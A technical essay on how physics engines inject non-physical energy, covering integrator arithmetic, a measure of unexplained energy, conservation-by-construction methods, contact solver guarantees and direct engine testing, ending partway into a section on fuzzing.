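# Using adversarial policy search to find energy injection in physics engines

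## How a physics engine gains energy, and how to measure it

A physics engine is software that computes the motion of bodies in small time steps. Games and animated films use engines to make objects fall and collide. Robotics researchers use them to train and test machines when doing so in a workshop would be slow, costly or dangerous. The user describes the bodies, the joints between them and the motors that drive them. The engine works out where everything will be a few milliseconds later, then repeats the calculation from there.

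A real machine's mechanical energy (its kinetic energy plus the potential energy due to its height and its springs) rises only if something does work on it. A physics engine approximates the laws of mechanics, and its approximations can cause energy injection, in which a simulated machine gains energy that no motor or outside force supplied. Small amounts usually go unnoticed, but large amounts make the model shake or fly apart.

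Optimizers often find such errors even when nobody is looking for them, as Karl Sims noticed in 1994 with the virtual creatures he evolved. One proposal is to search for the errors deliberately. An engineer would train a controller whose only reward is the simulation's unaccounted-for energy, then examine what the controller has learned to do. The controller is usually called a policy, which is a rule that chooses motor commands from the machine's state, and policy search is any optimization over policies or over fixed sequences of commands. The search can use an evolutionary algorithm, gradients, or reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization* (Chandra, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) trains typical robot policies, in which a neural network takes in the state of an arm and outputs a torque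 for each joint.

The whole proposal depends on the reward. A careless measure of the motors' work rewards a policy for energy that never existed, so defining the reward takes some arithmetic.

### One update

An engine advances by a fixed interval, the time step h. *ComFree-Sim* (2026), which describes an engine for graphics processors, divides the work of mainstream robotics engines into collision detection, contact resolution and time integration. With motors added, one update has four parts:

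1. The policy reads the state and issues a command, and a model of each motor turns the command into a force or a torque.
2. Contact detection finds the bodies that touch or overlap. For each pair it records where they meet, which way the surfaces face and how deep the overlap is.
3. The contact solver computes the forces that keep touching bodies apart, with friction. Many engines compute impulses (force multiplied by time) in place of forces.
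4. The integrator turns the forces into new velocities and the velocities into new positions.

The order varies a little between engines. MuJoCo, which is widely used in robotics research, detects contacts before it computes motor forces. It calls the user's control routine as late in the step as possible, after computing everything that depends only on the state. According to its *Numerical Methods Primer*, DART first updates the velocities, then corrects them with contact impulses, and then moves the bodies.

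Whatever order the engine does its updates in, it holds constant during each step some quantity that in reality changes continuously. For example, it applies the spring force from the start of a step until the end, even though the spring's length has changed by then. This causes energy errors, and how large they grow depends mostly on the integrator.

### The spring that winds itself up

The simplest integrator is explicit Euler. It computes the acceleration a from the current state and then updates velocity v and position x using only old values:

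v_new = v + h·a
x_new = x + h·v

Semi-implicit Euler differs in one symbol. It moves the body with the velocity it has just computed:

v_new = v + h·a
x_new = x + h·v_new

MuJoCo's documentation describes both rules and says the engine omits explicit Euler because the semi-implicit rule is strictly better. ArtiSynth, another simulator, offers both. Its manual, *Mechanical Models II*, says that the semi-implicit rule, also called symplectic Euler, conserves energy better.

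A mass on a spring shows how much the one symbol matters. Let the mass be m and let it oscillate at angular frequency ω, so that the spring accelerates it by −ω²x. Its energy is E = ½mv² + ½mω²x². Put the explicit rule into that formula:

E_new = ½m(v − hω²x)² + ½mω²(x + hv)² = (1 + (hω)²)·E

The cross terms cancel, so each step multiplies the energy by a number greater than one, whatever the position and velocity. On a plot of ωx against v, a real oscillator moves around a circle whose squared radius is proportional to the energy. Explicit Euler steps along the tangent to this circle, so it always lands outside the circle, where the energy is higher.

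If ω = 10 rad/s, about one and a half oscillations per second, and h = 0.01 s, then hω is 0.1 and each step multiplies the energy by 1.01. After one second, or 100 steps, the spring holds about 2.7 times its initial energy, and after ten seconds about 21,000 times. With a step ten times smaller, the energy grows by only about 10 percent in the first second, but the growth is still exponential. The spring gains this energy while the motors are off, so a policy doesn't need a sophisticated strategy to get it.

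Under semi-implicit Euler, the same spring's energy swings about 5 percent above and below its starting value twice in each oscillation. The error doesn't accumulate, because the method conserves a slightly altered quantity called a modified energy.

Dropping explicit Euler did not stop engines from gaining energy. MuJoCo's documentation describes a complicated pendulum whose simulation quickly diverges under the engine's semi-implicit Euler integrator, and also under the integrator that the same page recommends for most models. A fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the forces four times per step, conserves the pendulum's energy well, while a fully velocity-implicit method makes it lose energy. According to the documentation, fast-spinning bodies of uneven shape can also gain energy and diverge when an integrator treats gyroscopic forces explicitly.

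Joints can also add energy. *Kamino* (2026) compares engines on a four-bar linkage, a closed loop of rigid links. Most settings lost energy, but with stiff joint constraints the engine MJWarp added some, and it added the most at medium stiffness, presumably through a resonance. Testing only the softest and stiffest settings would therefore have missed the worst case. Contact can add energy too. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a false contact that accelerated a can from 0.2 to 22 m/s in a single step, with no robot link touching it.

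### Unexplained energy

What these cases have in common is a rise in energy without work to match. Over any stretch of simulated time, let ΔE be the change in the machine's mechanical energy and W the net work that motors and other outside agents did on it. The unexplained energy is the difference:

U = ΔE − W

W is negative when the motors absorb more energy than they deliver, such as when a robot lowers a weight. "Outside agents" means anything else in the model that can push on the machine, such as a moving belt under its feet or a hand the user scripted.

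Chandra and colleagues use a quantity closely related to U. They note that in a machine without friction, energy must change at a rate equal to joint velocity times torque, and they penalize any departure from that balance while training a network to predict the arm's accelerations. They say the penalty is meant to stop policies from exploiting integration errors to gain free energy, but they don't measure whether policies do this. The penalty takes the absolute value of the mismatch, whereas finding injection requires keeping the sign to distinguish added energy from energy lost to friction.

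Suppose friction and damping remove an amount of energy D, which cannot be negative, and the engine injects an amount I. Then ΔE = W − D + I, and so U = I − D. A positive U therefore proves injection of at least that size, without any need to measure friction, which is awkward to add up in a contact solver. A negative U does not rule out injection. If friction takes 5 joules while the engine adds 3, U is −2 joules, which looks like ordinary energy loss. Numerical losses from the integrator can hide an injection in the same way. In the *Kamino* comparison, every solver lost energy through numerical integration alone at 1,000 steps per second, some much more than others.

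A physics engine can make damping add energy, although physical damping only removes it. Suppose a damper gives a mass an acceleration of −cv, so that explicit integration with time step h gives v_new = (1 − hc)·v. If hc is 3, the mass leaves the step at −2v with four times its kinetic energy, and U correctly counts this as injection. Damping can also add energy because the model itself is wrong. MuJoCo lets users describe damping by a polynomial in velocity, and some coefficients produce a force in the direction of motion, which adds energy. The compiler leaves it to the user to check for this. A positive U from such a model is correct, but the fault lies in the model file, not the engine.

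### Bounded swings and repeatable gains

A positive U can also be harmless. The spring under semi-implicit Euler has no motor, so W is zero and U is simply the change in energy. If the spring starts with 10 joules, U oscillates forever between about plus and minus half a joule. By the definition above, the engine has injected about half a joule each time U peaks, but nobody can collect that energy because the engine removes it within a fraction of an oscillation.

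Collisions produce the same kind of blip. In *Energy-Controllable Time Integration for Elastodynamic Contact* (2026), a simulated bouncing ball keeps nearly constant energy apart from short spikes when it hits the ground. Soft contacts can also store energy in the overlap between two bodies, as a compressed spring does. If the measurement of E omits this energy, U will jump upward when the bodies separate, even though the engine has only released stored energy.

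A policy with U as its reward would exploit swings like these by steering the machine to the state where the energy error raises U most and stopping there. To exclude this, the strict criterion requires a repeatable gain, which is a control cycle that returns the machine to its starting state while the motors take out more energy than they put in. At the end of such a cycle, ΔE is zero and W is negative, so U is positive, and the cycle can be repeated.

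Control theorists call a system cyclo-dissipative if the net energy supplied to it over every closed cycle is zero or more. *Classical Thermodynamics Revisited* (2020) explains that such a system can dissipate energy but cannot generate it. An engine has a repeatable gain exactly when it is not cyclo-dissipative.

The theory explains why a swing must stay bounded. Suppose there is some function S of the machine's state, not necessarily its true energy, that never rises by more than the work supplied: ΔS ≤ W. This is a storage function. Then

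U = ΔE − W ≤ ΔE − ΔS

The right-hand side is the change in E − S, which depends only on the machine's starting and current states. It can be positive during the motion, but it cannot exceed the range of E − S, and it is zero whenever the machine returns to its starting state. For the semi-implicit spring, the modified energy is such an S.

*Cyclo-dissipativity revisited* (van der Schaft, 2020) proves a converse for systems that can reach every state from some ground state and return to it. If no cycle through the ground state yields energy, then a storage function exists. For each state x, the most energy that can be extracted on the way back to the ground state cannot exceed the least energy that must be supplied to reach x from it, because otherwise joining the two paths would make a cycle that yields energy. Each of these amounts, as a function of x, is then a storage function. The proof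 is for continuous time, but the argument only joins paths end to end, so it also works with sums over time steps.

The result implies that a repeatable gain is a stronger finding than a positive U alone. A defender of the engine can always attribute a positive U to using the wrong energy in the formula, and claim that some corrected energy would balance. Sometimes the defender is right, as with the spring. But if even one cycle produces a repeatable gain, no corrected energy of any form can balance.

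In practice, a simulated machine seldom returns to exactly the same state. Besides joint angles and velocities, MuJoCo carries motor activations and the contact solver's initial guess from step to step, and its documentation notes that tiny differences grow quickly once bodies touch. Repeating the cycle largely overcomes this problem. If each cycle gains g joules, n cycles gain n·g, while a bounded fluctuation in energy contributes no more in the hundredth cycle than in the first. A walking machine on level ground also need not return to the same spot, because its energy and dynamics don't depend on its horizontal position.

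### What counts as the motors' work

Both U and the repeatable gain depend on W. The textbook formula for W, force times displacement, gives wrong values even when the simulation is working correctly.

Take a free mass m with no spring, no friction and no contact. A motor pushes it with a constant force f for one step. Both Euler rules change the velocity from v to v + hf/m, so the kinetic energy changes by

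ΔE = hf·v + h²f²/(2m)

This is also the exact physical answer for a constant force over that time. Calculating the work as force times displacement instead gives an error that depends on the integration rule. Explicit Euler moves the mass by hv, so the calculated work is hf·v, which is too little by h²f²/(2m). Semi-implicit Euler moves it by h(v + hf/m), so the calculated work is hf·v + h²f²/m, which is too much by the same amount.

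For a 1 kg mass, a 100 N force and a 0.01 s step, the discrepancy is 0.5 J. If the mass starts from rest, it ends the step at 1 m/s with 0.5 J of kinetic energy. Under explicit Euler, it has not moved yet, so force times displacement gives zero work and the mass appears to have gained 0.5 J too much. Under semi-implicit Euler, it has moved 1 cm, so the same calculation gives 1 J of work and 0.5 J appears to be missing.

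The error depends on the square of the force, so it does not average out when the force changes direction. A motor that pushes left and right on alternate steps adds 0.5 J of error each step, or 50 J per second at 100 steps per second, while the mass barely moves. In an explicit engine, an optimizer rewarded for this false U would learn to switch its motors back and forth at full force. Engines actually use semi-implicit rules, which make the false term negative and easier to overlook. It would count against every hard push and could hide a real energy gain.

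The remedy is to multiply the impulse, hf, by the mean of the old and new velocities:

W = hf · (v + v_new)/2

For the free mass this equals hf·v + h²f²/(2m), the exact change in energy, under either rule. The same definition works for machines with many joints. If the engine holds the machine's inertia fixed during the velocity update, as single-step integrators do, the change in kinetic energy in that update equals the sum of all impulses, each multiplied by the mean velocity at the point or joint where it acts. This gives the exact contribution of every motor and contact, even when a contact impulse arrives in the same step as a motor's push. Any remaining mismatch comes from forces and position changes that fail to balance, and U is meant to detect it. From here on, "work" has this meaning.

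The formula needs the impulse the engine applied. Several of MuJoCo's integrators evaluate velocity-dependent forces partly at the end of the step, and its newest one, from September 2026, also evaluates the forces of motors that track a target position this way. For such motors, h times the force at the start of the step is not the impulse the machine received.

The energy must also be measured at the right instant. After a step, MuJoCo's stored quantities still describe the state before the update unless the user recomputes them. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) reports this lag in Reacher, a standard benchmark with a two-joint arm, where the joint angles come from one point in the step and the fingertip position from another. The inconsistency was only a few parts in a billion, and one extra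 call to recompute the stored values removed it. When measuring U, however, a one-step lag would pair the work of one step with the energy change of another.

A value of U below the integrator's ordinary energy drift gives no information about the rest of the engine. In the same paper's results for Acrobot, a two-link swinging robot, the relative energy drift of the Runge-Kutta integrator is 3.55 × 10⁻³ at the benchmark's default step of 0.2 s, about 4 × 10⁻⁶ at 0.05 s, and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ at 0.01 s. At the default step, the drift is so large that the paper's energy check could not detect even a 30 percent error in a link's mass or length.

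### Three views of how to find the faults

Researchers agree that physics engines should not inject energy, but they disagree about how to prevent it. Some prefer to rely on proof, using a structure-preserving integrator, which preserves some property of exact mechanics (phase-space area, momentum or energy) across time steps. They see little point in training a policy to search for energy errors if the mathematics already bounds them.

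Others would test the engine directly, both with scenes whose correct energy balance is known and with fuzzing (automated testing on many generated inputs). They expect these tests to require fewer resources than training a policy and to be better at locating the fault in the engine.

Advocates of policy search answer that testers check only the situations they think of, and that exploiting a fault for long may require an odd posture and precisely timed commands. An optimizer rewarded with U would push toward such combinations without anyone having to imagine them.

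The dispute is about what energy a policy can still extract from an engine whose integrator provably conserves it, given that the proof may not cover contacts, friction and motors. It is also about whether anyone can tell an artifact from a surprising but physically sound strategy. If direct tests take little compute, the advocates of search have to show what a search finds that the tests miss, and what an engineer may conclude when it finds nothing.

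## The case for conservation by construction

Some people would rather prove conservation than search for violations, because a search can test only finitely many states and commands, however well chosen. A theorem about the update rule covers every state that meets its conditions, including postures nobody would think to try, and it still holds when the user loads a different robot. Proponents of this approach want to write down a storage function for the engine, because an engine that has one cannot produce a repeatable energy gain.

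The choice of update rule can determine whether simulated planets keep their orbits. *Dynamics, numerical analysis, and some geometry* (Gauckler, Hairer and Lubich, 2017) compares four versions of Euler's method that differ only in whether each update uses old or new values. Each version simulated the sun and the five outer planets (counting Pluto) for 200,000 days, or about 550 years. With explicit Euler, the planets spiralled outwards. With implicit Euler, which uses only new values, they spiralled inwards, fell into the sun and flew out again. The two mixed versions, including the semi-implicit rule, kept the orbits qualitatively right even with a much larger time step. Their energy error stayed small and bounded, in proportion to the step size.

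### Why the spring's energy stays in a band

The mixed versions are symplectic. For a machine with one position and one velocity, this means they preserve area on a plot of position against velocity. When every point in a small patch of starting states advances by one step, the patch changes shape but covers the same area. For machines with more moving parts, the preserved quantity is a sum of such areas, one for each pair of position and momentum.

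For a spring, the first line of the semi-implicit rule shifts each point's velocity by an amount that depends only on position, and the second line shifts its position by an amount that depends only on the new velocity. Each shift is a shear, like pushing a deck of cards sideways, so it preserves area. Explicit Euler instead multiplies both the area and the spring's energy by 1 + (hω)² at every step.

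Preserving area does not by itself keep the energy steady. For a spring with unit mass, though, the semi-implicit rule also keeps this quantity exactly constant:

Ẽ = ½(v² + ω²x²) − ½hω²xv

This is the modified energy mentioned earlier. To check that it is constant, substitute v_new = v − hω²x and x_new = x + h·v_new:

Before the step: Ẽ = ½v·v_new + ½ω²x² = ½v_new² + ½ω²·x·x_new
After the step: Ẽ = ½v_new² + ½ω²·x_new·(x_new − h·v_new) = ½v_new² + ½ω²·x·x_new

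The two values agree exactly for any step size. The true energy E differs from Ẽ only by the last term, ½hω²xv, which is never larger than ½hω times E. If hω is 0.1, that is the 5 percent swing described earlier. An alarm on unexplained energy should allow for the full band, because a 10-joule spring that starts at the bottom of the band can gain about one joule on the way to the top.

The bound fails when the step is too long. On a plot of ωx against v, the states with a given Ẽ form an ellipse when hω is less than 2. Above 2, they form a hyperbola, and the energy can grow without limit even though Ẽ is still exactly constant. At hω = 2.1, the spring's amplitude eventually almost doubles at every step. With a step of 2 milliseconds, the limit corresponds to a spring that oscillates about 160 times per second. Hairer, Lubich and Wanner (2003), in *Geometric numerical integration illustrated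 by the Störmer–Verlet method*, find the same limit for Störmer–Verlet, another symplectic integrator, which updates the velocity by half a step, then the position by a full step, then the velocity by the remaining half. Researchers in molecular dynamics have used this method since 1967.

### From the spring to other machines

For most machines nobody can write down an exactly conserved quantity like Ẽ. Numerical analysts get close to one by backward error analysis. The usual way to judge an integrator is to ask how far its result lies from the exact solution of the given equation. Backward error analysis asks which slightly different equation the integrator solves exactly. If the true equation is ẏ = f(y), where y is the machine's state, the modified one has the form

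ẏ = f(y) + h·f₁(y) + h²·f₂(y) + …

The correction terms depend on the integrator. Suppose the original system is Hamiltonian, meaning that a single energy function of positions and momenta determines its motion. If the integrator is symplectic, each correction term also comes from an energy function. The modified system then conserves a modified energy, which is the sum of these functions and the original energy. If the integrator is not symplectic, its correction terms usually push the energy steadily in one direction.

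The series generally doesn't converge. In an example that Hairer and colleagues work out, its terms shrink and then grow without limit, and the smaller the step, the later the growth begins. The remedy is to cut the series off near its smallest term. Benettin and Giorgilli showed in 1994 that the cut-off equation then misses the integrator's result by no more than a constant times h·e^(−c/h) per step, where c depends on the system. Adding up these errors gives the main theorem, which is that for a symplectic method of order r, the true energy stays within an error proportional to h^r of its initial value for a time of up to e^(c/2h). Halving the step squares that time. *Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems* (2021) points out that for integrators that aren't symplectic, the energy error typically grows in proportion to the elapsed time.

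The modified equation often describes the computed motion well even at coarse steps. Hairer and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a step of 0.9, in units where small swings have a period of about 6.3. They kept only the first correction to the pendulum's energy and drew the curve on which this corrected energy is constant. The computed states fell close to the curve.

### What the theorem assumes

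The guarantee holds only under all of these conditions:

- One energy function of positions and momenta determines the motion. There is no friction or damping, and no motor or other outside influence acts on the machine.
- The forces are smooth. A bound over times up to any chosen power of 1/h needs forces with enough derivatives, and the exponentially long times need analytic forces, which a power series describes around every point.
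- The time step is constant. Gauckler and colleagues warn that standard methods of adjusting the step during the simulation destroy all the benefits of a symplectic integrator.
- The computed motion stays in a bounded region of positions and momenta.
- The step is short compared with the machine's fastest oscillation, so that hω is much less than 1 for the highest frequency present.

Practitioners often break the last condition. According to Hairer and colleagues, molecular dynamics routinely uses values of hω around one half. The "exponentially small" error is then no longer small, so backward error analysis can't prove the long-term energy bound, even though the computed energy often behaves well. The Störmer–Verlet method is also time-symmetric, so running it backwards from the final state retraces every step. Hairer and colleagues use this property instead of symplecticity to prove the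 same bound, and the argument extends to some oscillating systems in which hω isn't small.

A robot that pushes off the floor violates the first two conditions because it uses motors and makes contact with the floor. Advocates of search concentrate on such cases.

### Integrators for jointed machines

Another way to get a symplectic integrator starts from the principle of stationary action. The action is kinetic minus potential energy, summed over time, and a real motion is one for which small changes of path leave the action unchanged to first order. Marsden and West (2001), in *Discrete mechanics and variational integrators*, review methods that replace this integral by a sum over time steps and require the sum to be stationary. For a mass m with potential energy V, moving in a straight line within each step, the condition is

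m(x_next − 2x + x_previous)/h² = −V′(x)

This is the Störmer–Verlet method again. Every integrator derived this way is symplectic and obeys a discrete version of Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conserved quantities. If shifting or rotating the whole machine doesn't change the sum, the integrator conserves momentum or angular momentum exactly. Marsden and West's framework also covers external forces, dissipation and constraints such as joints. Kane, Marsden and colleagues (2000), in *Variational integrators and the Newmark algorithm for conservative and dissipative mechanical systems*, proved that the classical Newmark methods, familiar in engineering, belong to the same family. They believe this is one of the main reasons those methods work so well.

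The derivation matters for robots because when an engine describes a robot by its joint angles, the robot's inertia depends on its posture. The true symplectic Euler method then has the new momentum on both sides of its equation, so the engine has to solve for it. A rule that computes the acceleration from the current state and moves the joints with the new velocity avoids solving that equation, but it is not symplectic.

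A single joint with inertia e^(2q) at angle q and no force acting on it is enough to show this. Its acceleration is −v², so the semi-implicit rule gives v_new = v − hv². Each step multiplies area on the plot of position against momentum by (1 − 2hv)·e^(2h·v_new). For hv = 0.1 this factor is about 0.96, so a region loses about 4 percent of its area in one step. An engineer who reads "symplectic Euler" in a manual therefore can't assume that the theorem applies to an arm described by its joint angles.

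This may be part of why MuJoCo's complicated pendulum diverges under the semi-implicit rule. The engine's Runge–Kutta and velocity-implicit integrators aren't symplectic for jointed machines either. Runge–Kutta keeps the pendulum's energy steady because its error per step is small, but nothing in the method stops that error from accumulating. A MuJoCo user who wants conservation by construction would have to replace the integrator.

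### Conserving the energy itself

A band around the true energy is an awkward guarantee for anyone hunting small injections, because an injection narrower than the band can hide in it. Energy-momentum methods remove the band. Simo and Tarnow, in *The discrete energy-momentum method*, developed such algorithms for elastic bodies. The related discrete-gradient methods do the same for other systems, and their central trick fits in two lines. In place of the force at one instant, they use the average slope of the potential energy between the old and new positions. For a mass m that a motor pushes with force f:

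m(v_new − v)/h = −[V(x_new) − V(x)]/(x_new − x) + f
(x_new − x)/h = (v + v_new)/2

(When the position doesn't change, the ordinary force replaces the slope.) Multiply the first line by x_new − x and use the second line to replace that distance. The result is

½m·v_new² + V(x_new) − ½m·v² − V(x) = hf·(v + v_new)/2

The left-hand side is the change in energy, and the right-hand side is the motor's work as the previous section defined it. U is therefore exactly zero at every step, for any step length and any sequence of motor commands. The derivation doesn't need analytic forces. For a machine that moves without contact, this is the strongest result that supporters of conservation by construction can offer, because an optimizer can find no energy injection in the equations.

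The energy-conserving rule takes more computing time because the new position appears on both sides of the equation. The engine has to solve nonlinear equations at each step, usually by repeated approximation, and each round requires recomputing the forces and normally solving a linear system. The semi-implicit rule for the spring, by comparison, needs only one force evaluation. The engine must also stop iterating at some point, and any error left in the solution affects the energy balance. If the last round leaves a force r unbalanced, the energy changes by r times the distance moved, as if a small unmodelled motor had pushed the machine. For example, a residual force of 0.01 N in the direction of motion, at 1 m/s, adds 0.01 joules per second.

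Ideally, an integrator would be symplectic and conserve both energy and momentum exactly. This is possible for the spring, because the discrete-gradient method becomes the implicit midpoint rule, which is also symplectic. Its only error is in timing. At hω = 0.1, the simulated spring runs about 0.08 percent slow and is one full cycle behind after 1,200 oscillations.

For most systems, a theorem named after Ge and Marsden rules out a fixed-step integrator that exactly preserves energy, momenta and symplecticity. *Lie-Poisson Hamilton-Jacobi theory and Lie-Poisson integrators* (Ge and Marsden, 1988) constructs integrators that exactly preserve momenta and the algebraic structure behind symplecticity. According to the theorem, if a fixed-step integrator with these properties also preserves energy exactly, and the system has no conserved quantities besides its energy and momenta, then the integrator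 must follow the exact motion, apart from errors in timing.

Backward error analysis suggests why an integrator generally can't be symplectic and also conserve energy exactly. A symplectic integrator follows a system with its own modified energy. If it also conserves the true energy, and no other conserved quantity exists, the modified energy must be a function of the true energy. The integrator then follows the true system's exact path, though possibly at a different speed. No engine can compute a robot's exact path, so its designer has to choose between symplecticity and exact energy conservation. According to *Important Aspects of Geometric Numerical Integration*, the Störmer–Verlet method is symplectic and nearly conserves energy over extremely long times, but doesn't conserve it exactly even for a simple spring. Other methods give up symplecticity to conserve energy exactly.

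An integrator that conserves energy exactly is better than a symplectic one for exposing faults in an engine, because any U above the solver's tolerance points to a bug or to a force that the proof left out. With a symplectic integrator, someone must first work out how much energy error is harmless.

### What one can prove about contact

A contact solver can also come with an energy proof, under conditions that are simple to state. Take two surfaces that touch. Let u be the speed at which they separate just before the solver acts (negative if they approach), u_new the speed just afterwards, and λ the impulse that the solver applies. If m is the effective mass at the contact, then u_new = u + λ/m, and the solver changes the kinetic energy by

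ΔE = λ·u_new − λ²/(2m)

The second term can only remove energy. The first is zero if the solver meets the Signorini condition, under which surfaces can push but not pull, must not be approaching after the correction, and exert no force if they are separating. Friction that opposes any remaining sliding adds zero or a negative amount to the first term. A solver that satisfies these conditions exactly therefore can't raise the kinetic energy when it corrects the velocities. The same algebra in matrix form covers many contacts at once. For frictionless contact between elastic bodies, researchers have also built energy-momentum schemes and variants whose energy can only fall.

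The proof no longer applies once the solver also has to repair an overlap. To push two bodies apart by a depth d within one step, it must give them a separation speed of d/h, which makes the first term positive. With a 4 ms step, a body at rest with a 20 mm overlap leaves at 5 m/s. According to Zhou and colleagues, PhysX, the NVIDIA engine behind many robot benchmarks, removes an overlap this way within one step, up to a maximum speed the user can set. MuJoCo spreads the removal over several steps. Both approaches can keep the added speed small, but neither guarantees that it is zero.

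Engines also differ in how closely they satisfy the conditions. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) places Bullet, ODE, PhysX and DART in a family whose contact model satisfies the Signorini condition but distorts friction. Coulomb's law limits the friction force equally in every sliding direction, so the allowed forces form a cone. These models replace the cone with a pyramid, which biases friction towards the pyramid's corners. This friction still can't add energy, because it opposes the sliding as far as the pyramid allows. But PhysX doesn't solve the equations that define its family, so a proof about the model doesn't apply to the engine. MuJoCo relaxes the Signorini condition, so a loaded contact overlaps slightly and a sliding contact can transmit force across a gap.

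### Guarantees against overlap

Incremental Potential Contact (IPC) prevents overlap by adding a potential energy that grows without limit as the gap between two surfaces closes, and by checking the path of each trial movement for collisions. According to *Physical AI* (2026), IPC guarantees, under its assumptions, that deformable bodies never pass through each other and their mesh elements never turn inside out. The guarantee doesn't cover the stiffness, damping or friction of a real sponge or garment, which someone has to measure. Rigid IPC, a version for rigid bodies, guarantees that no step ends in an intersection.

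This is a theorem about positions. It removes one important source of injected energy, because a solver can't launch a body out of an overlap that never occurred. But it doesn't limit speed, and a body can gain energy without touching anything. Mainstream engines don't guarantee that bodies never overlap. *CRISP* (2026) compares a new simulator with MuJoCo and NVIDIA's Isaac Sim on inserting a peg into a hole, and notes that none of the three is strictly free of intersections. The new simulator had the lowest average penetration at almost all tolerances. MuJoCo had the highest in the configuration tested, which the paper attributes partly to missed contact points and partly to the compliance built into MuJoCo's contacts.

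Zhou and colleagues tested whether the guarantee matters in difficult contacts. They took 13 scenes from Rigid IPC's own unit tests, in which cubes, spikes and wedges land on edges, corners and one another, and ran each for five seconds in Rigid IPC, MuJoCo and PhysX. Rigid IPC used its original scene files and a 10 ms step. The other two used a 2 ms step, no friction, and the convex hull of each mesh, which fills in any hollows. The scenes contain no robot, so nothing should move much faster than a falling body. They counted an error when any body exceeded 1.5 times the speed it could reach by falling freely from the scene's highest starting point.

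Rigid IPC and MuJoCo had no errors, and PhysX had one. The PhysX error came from a heavy cube landing on a light one. The two overlapped by 32 mm, and the light cube left at 63 m/s, or 4.73 times the free-fall speed. It had about 22 times the kinetic energy a fall could give it. In Rigid IPC, neither cube exceeded 3.04 m/s, and both came to rest.

PhysX clearly injected energy, and an intersection guarantee would have prevented it. The zero failure counts are weaker evidence, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so a body can carry more than twice the energy its fall accounts for and still pass. MuJoCo passed all 13 scenes without any guarantee, so these scenes can't show what Rigid IPC's proof adds over MuJoCo's soft contacts. Two engines can also pass the same scene with very different results. In a scene where two edges meet, the fastest body reached 18.34 m/s in Rigid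 IPC and 2.39 m/s in MuJoCo, and neither was faster than free fall.

MuJoCo did less well in *A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (2026), where a controller drives a 34-gram sphere into a 0.8 kg block. After an oblique impact tilted the block, MuJoCo let it sink repeatedly into the ground, and the block's kinetic energy rose rapidly. The paper calls this an injection of non-physical energy and reports smooth motion from its own method, which enforces the contact conditions as constraints. The paper proposes a rival to MuJoCo, and its plots show the block's kinetic and potential energy without subtracting the sphere's work, so they don't give a value for U.

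## The case for testing the engine directly

A conservation proof applies to equations, and the program that implements them may still contain a wrong sign, a solver that stops too early or a contact rule that no theorem covers. Supporters of direct testing therefore run the program and check the results. Each test needs a scene to simulate and an oracle, which is a check for whether the result is wrong. If a test takes seconds, engineers can rerun it after every code change, and if a small scene fails, they have few places to look for the fault.

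### Scenes with a known energy balance

Even a falling ball can reveal a lot. Only gravity acts on it, so its energy should stay constant. Let its mass be m, its upward velocity v and the acceleration of gravity g. The semi-implicit rule changes the velocity to v − hg and the height by h·(v − hg), so in each step the energy changes by

ΔE = ½m(v − hg)² − ½mv² + mg·h·(v − hg) = −½mg²h²

With semi-implicit Euler and a 2 ms step, a 1 kg ball that falls for one second should lose 0.096 J of total energy while gaining about 48 J of kinetic energy. The tester can require this loss to within rounding error instead of accepting any small change. A gain of 0.096 J means the engine used explicit Euler, which moves the ball with its old velocity. Any other value means something else is acting on the ball, such as air drag that the engine applies by default.

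In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov ran two larger scenes of this kind in Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX. One was a chain of five links with frictionless hinges, offset so that the links couldn't collide. The other, which they called the astronaut, was a humanoid floating without gravity or a floor. For the energy test they also switched off the astronaut's motors, joint limits and contacts between limbs. They set the joints moving, recorded the position and velocity of every body, and computed how far the total energy drifted. A smaller time step usually makes an engine more accurate but slower, so they plotted the drift against simulation speed.

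MuJoCo's Runge–Kutta integrator had the lowest energy drift by orders of magnitude, but engines that store each body's position separately conserved linear momentum better than MuJoCo, which stores joint angles. ODE conserved the astronaut's angular momentum very well, probably because it treats Coriolis forces (which arise from rotation) semi-implicitly. The ranking applies only to the engines of that time, when Havok and PhysX left out Coriolis forces altogether.

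An energy test alone can miss an omission like that. Suppose a body of uneven shape spins freely in an engine that ignores these forces. Its angular velocity never changes, so it keeps turning about the same axis with the same kinetic energy, and the engine passes the energy test. A real body would wobble. The simulated body's angular momentum, which should be constant, rotates around the axis, so a momentum test detects the fault immediately.

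These tests need little computing time. On a desktop processor, MuJoCo advanced the chain by about 243,000 steps per second, and PhysX, the slowest engine, by about 6,400. At those speeds, ten simulated seconds with a 1 ms step take between 0.04 and 1.6 seconds to compute.

An energy test can include contact if the collisions are perfectly elastic. Kang and Hwangbo's benchmark has one such test with 666 elastic balls, along with energy and momentum tests of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Kang and Hwangbo develop RaiSim, one of the engines they compare, and Erez and colleagues develop MuJoCo. Each group's choice of scenes may favour its own engine, but anyone can reuse the scenes to check a single engine.

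### Scenes without a known answer

Most robots have motors and friction, so they don't conserve energy or momentum. For such machines, Erez and colleagues measured how consistent each engine's results were across time steps. They first simulated the machine with a step of 1/64 ms and used the result as that engine's reference. Then they restarted from points along the reference, simulated a short stretch with a longer step, and averaged how far the bodies deviated from the reference. The stretches had to be short because once a machine has left the reference path, moving further away from it may be physically correct.

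This test works with motors, friction and contacts, but it detects only errors that shrink with the time step. If an engine uses the wrong mass, or a damper that pushes in the direction of motion, its results still converge as the step gets smaller.

The comparison also showed that results from free motion don't carry over to contact. The Runge–Kutta integrator lost its advantage once bodies touched. In the hardest scene, a robotic hand clenched a capsule while the arm swung. All four engines in this test held the capsule if the time step was short enough. The longest step that worked was 16 ms in MuJoCo, 2 ms in PhysX, 1/4 ms in ODE and 1/32 ms in Bullet. A tester therefore has to run each scene at the step that users will choose, because a pass at 1 ms doesn't imply a pass at 4 ms.

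### Generating the tests automatically

A hand-built scene tests only what its author thought of, and fuzzing partly removes this limit. *PhyFu* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) presents a fuzzer for engines that compute gradients as well as motion. A gradient describes how the final state would change if the initial state changed slightly, which helps to optimize controllers.

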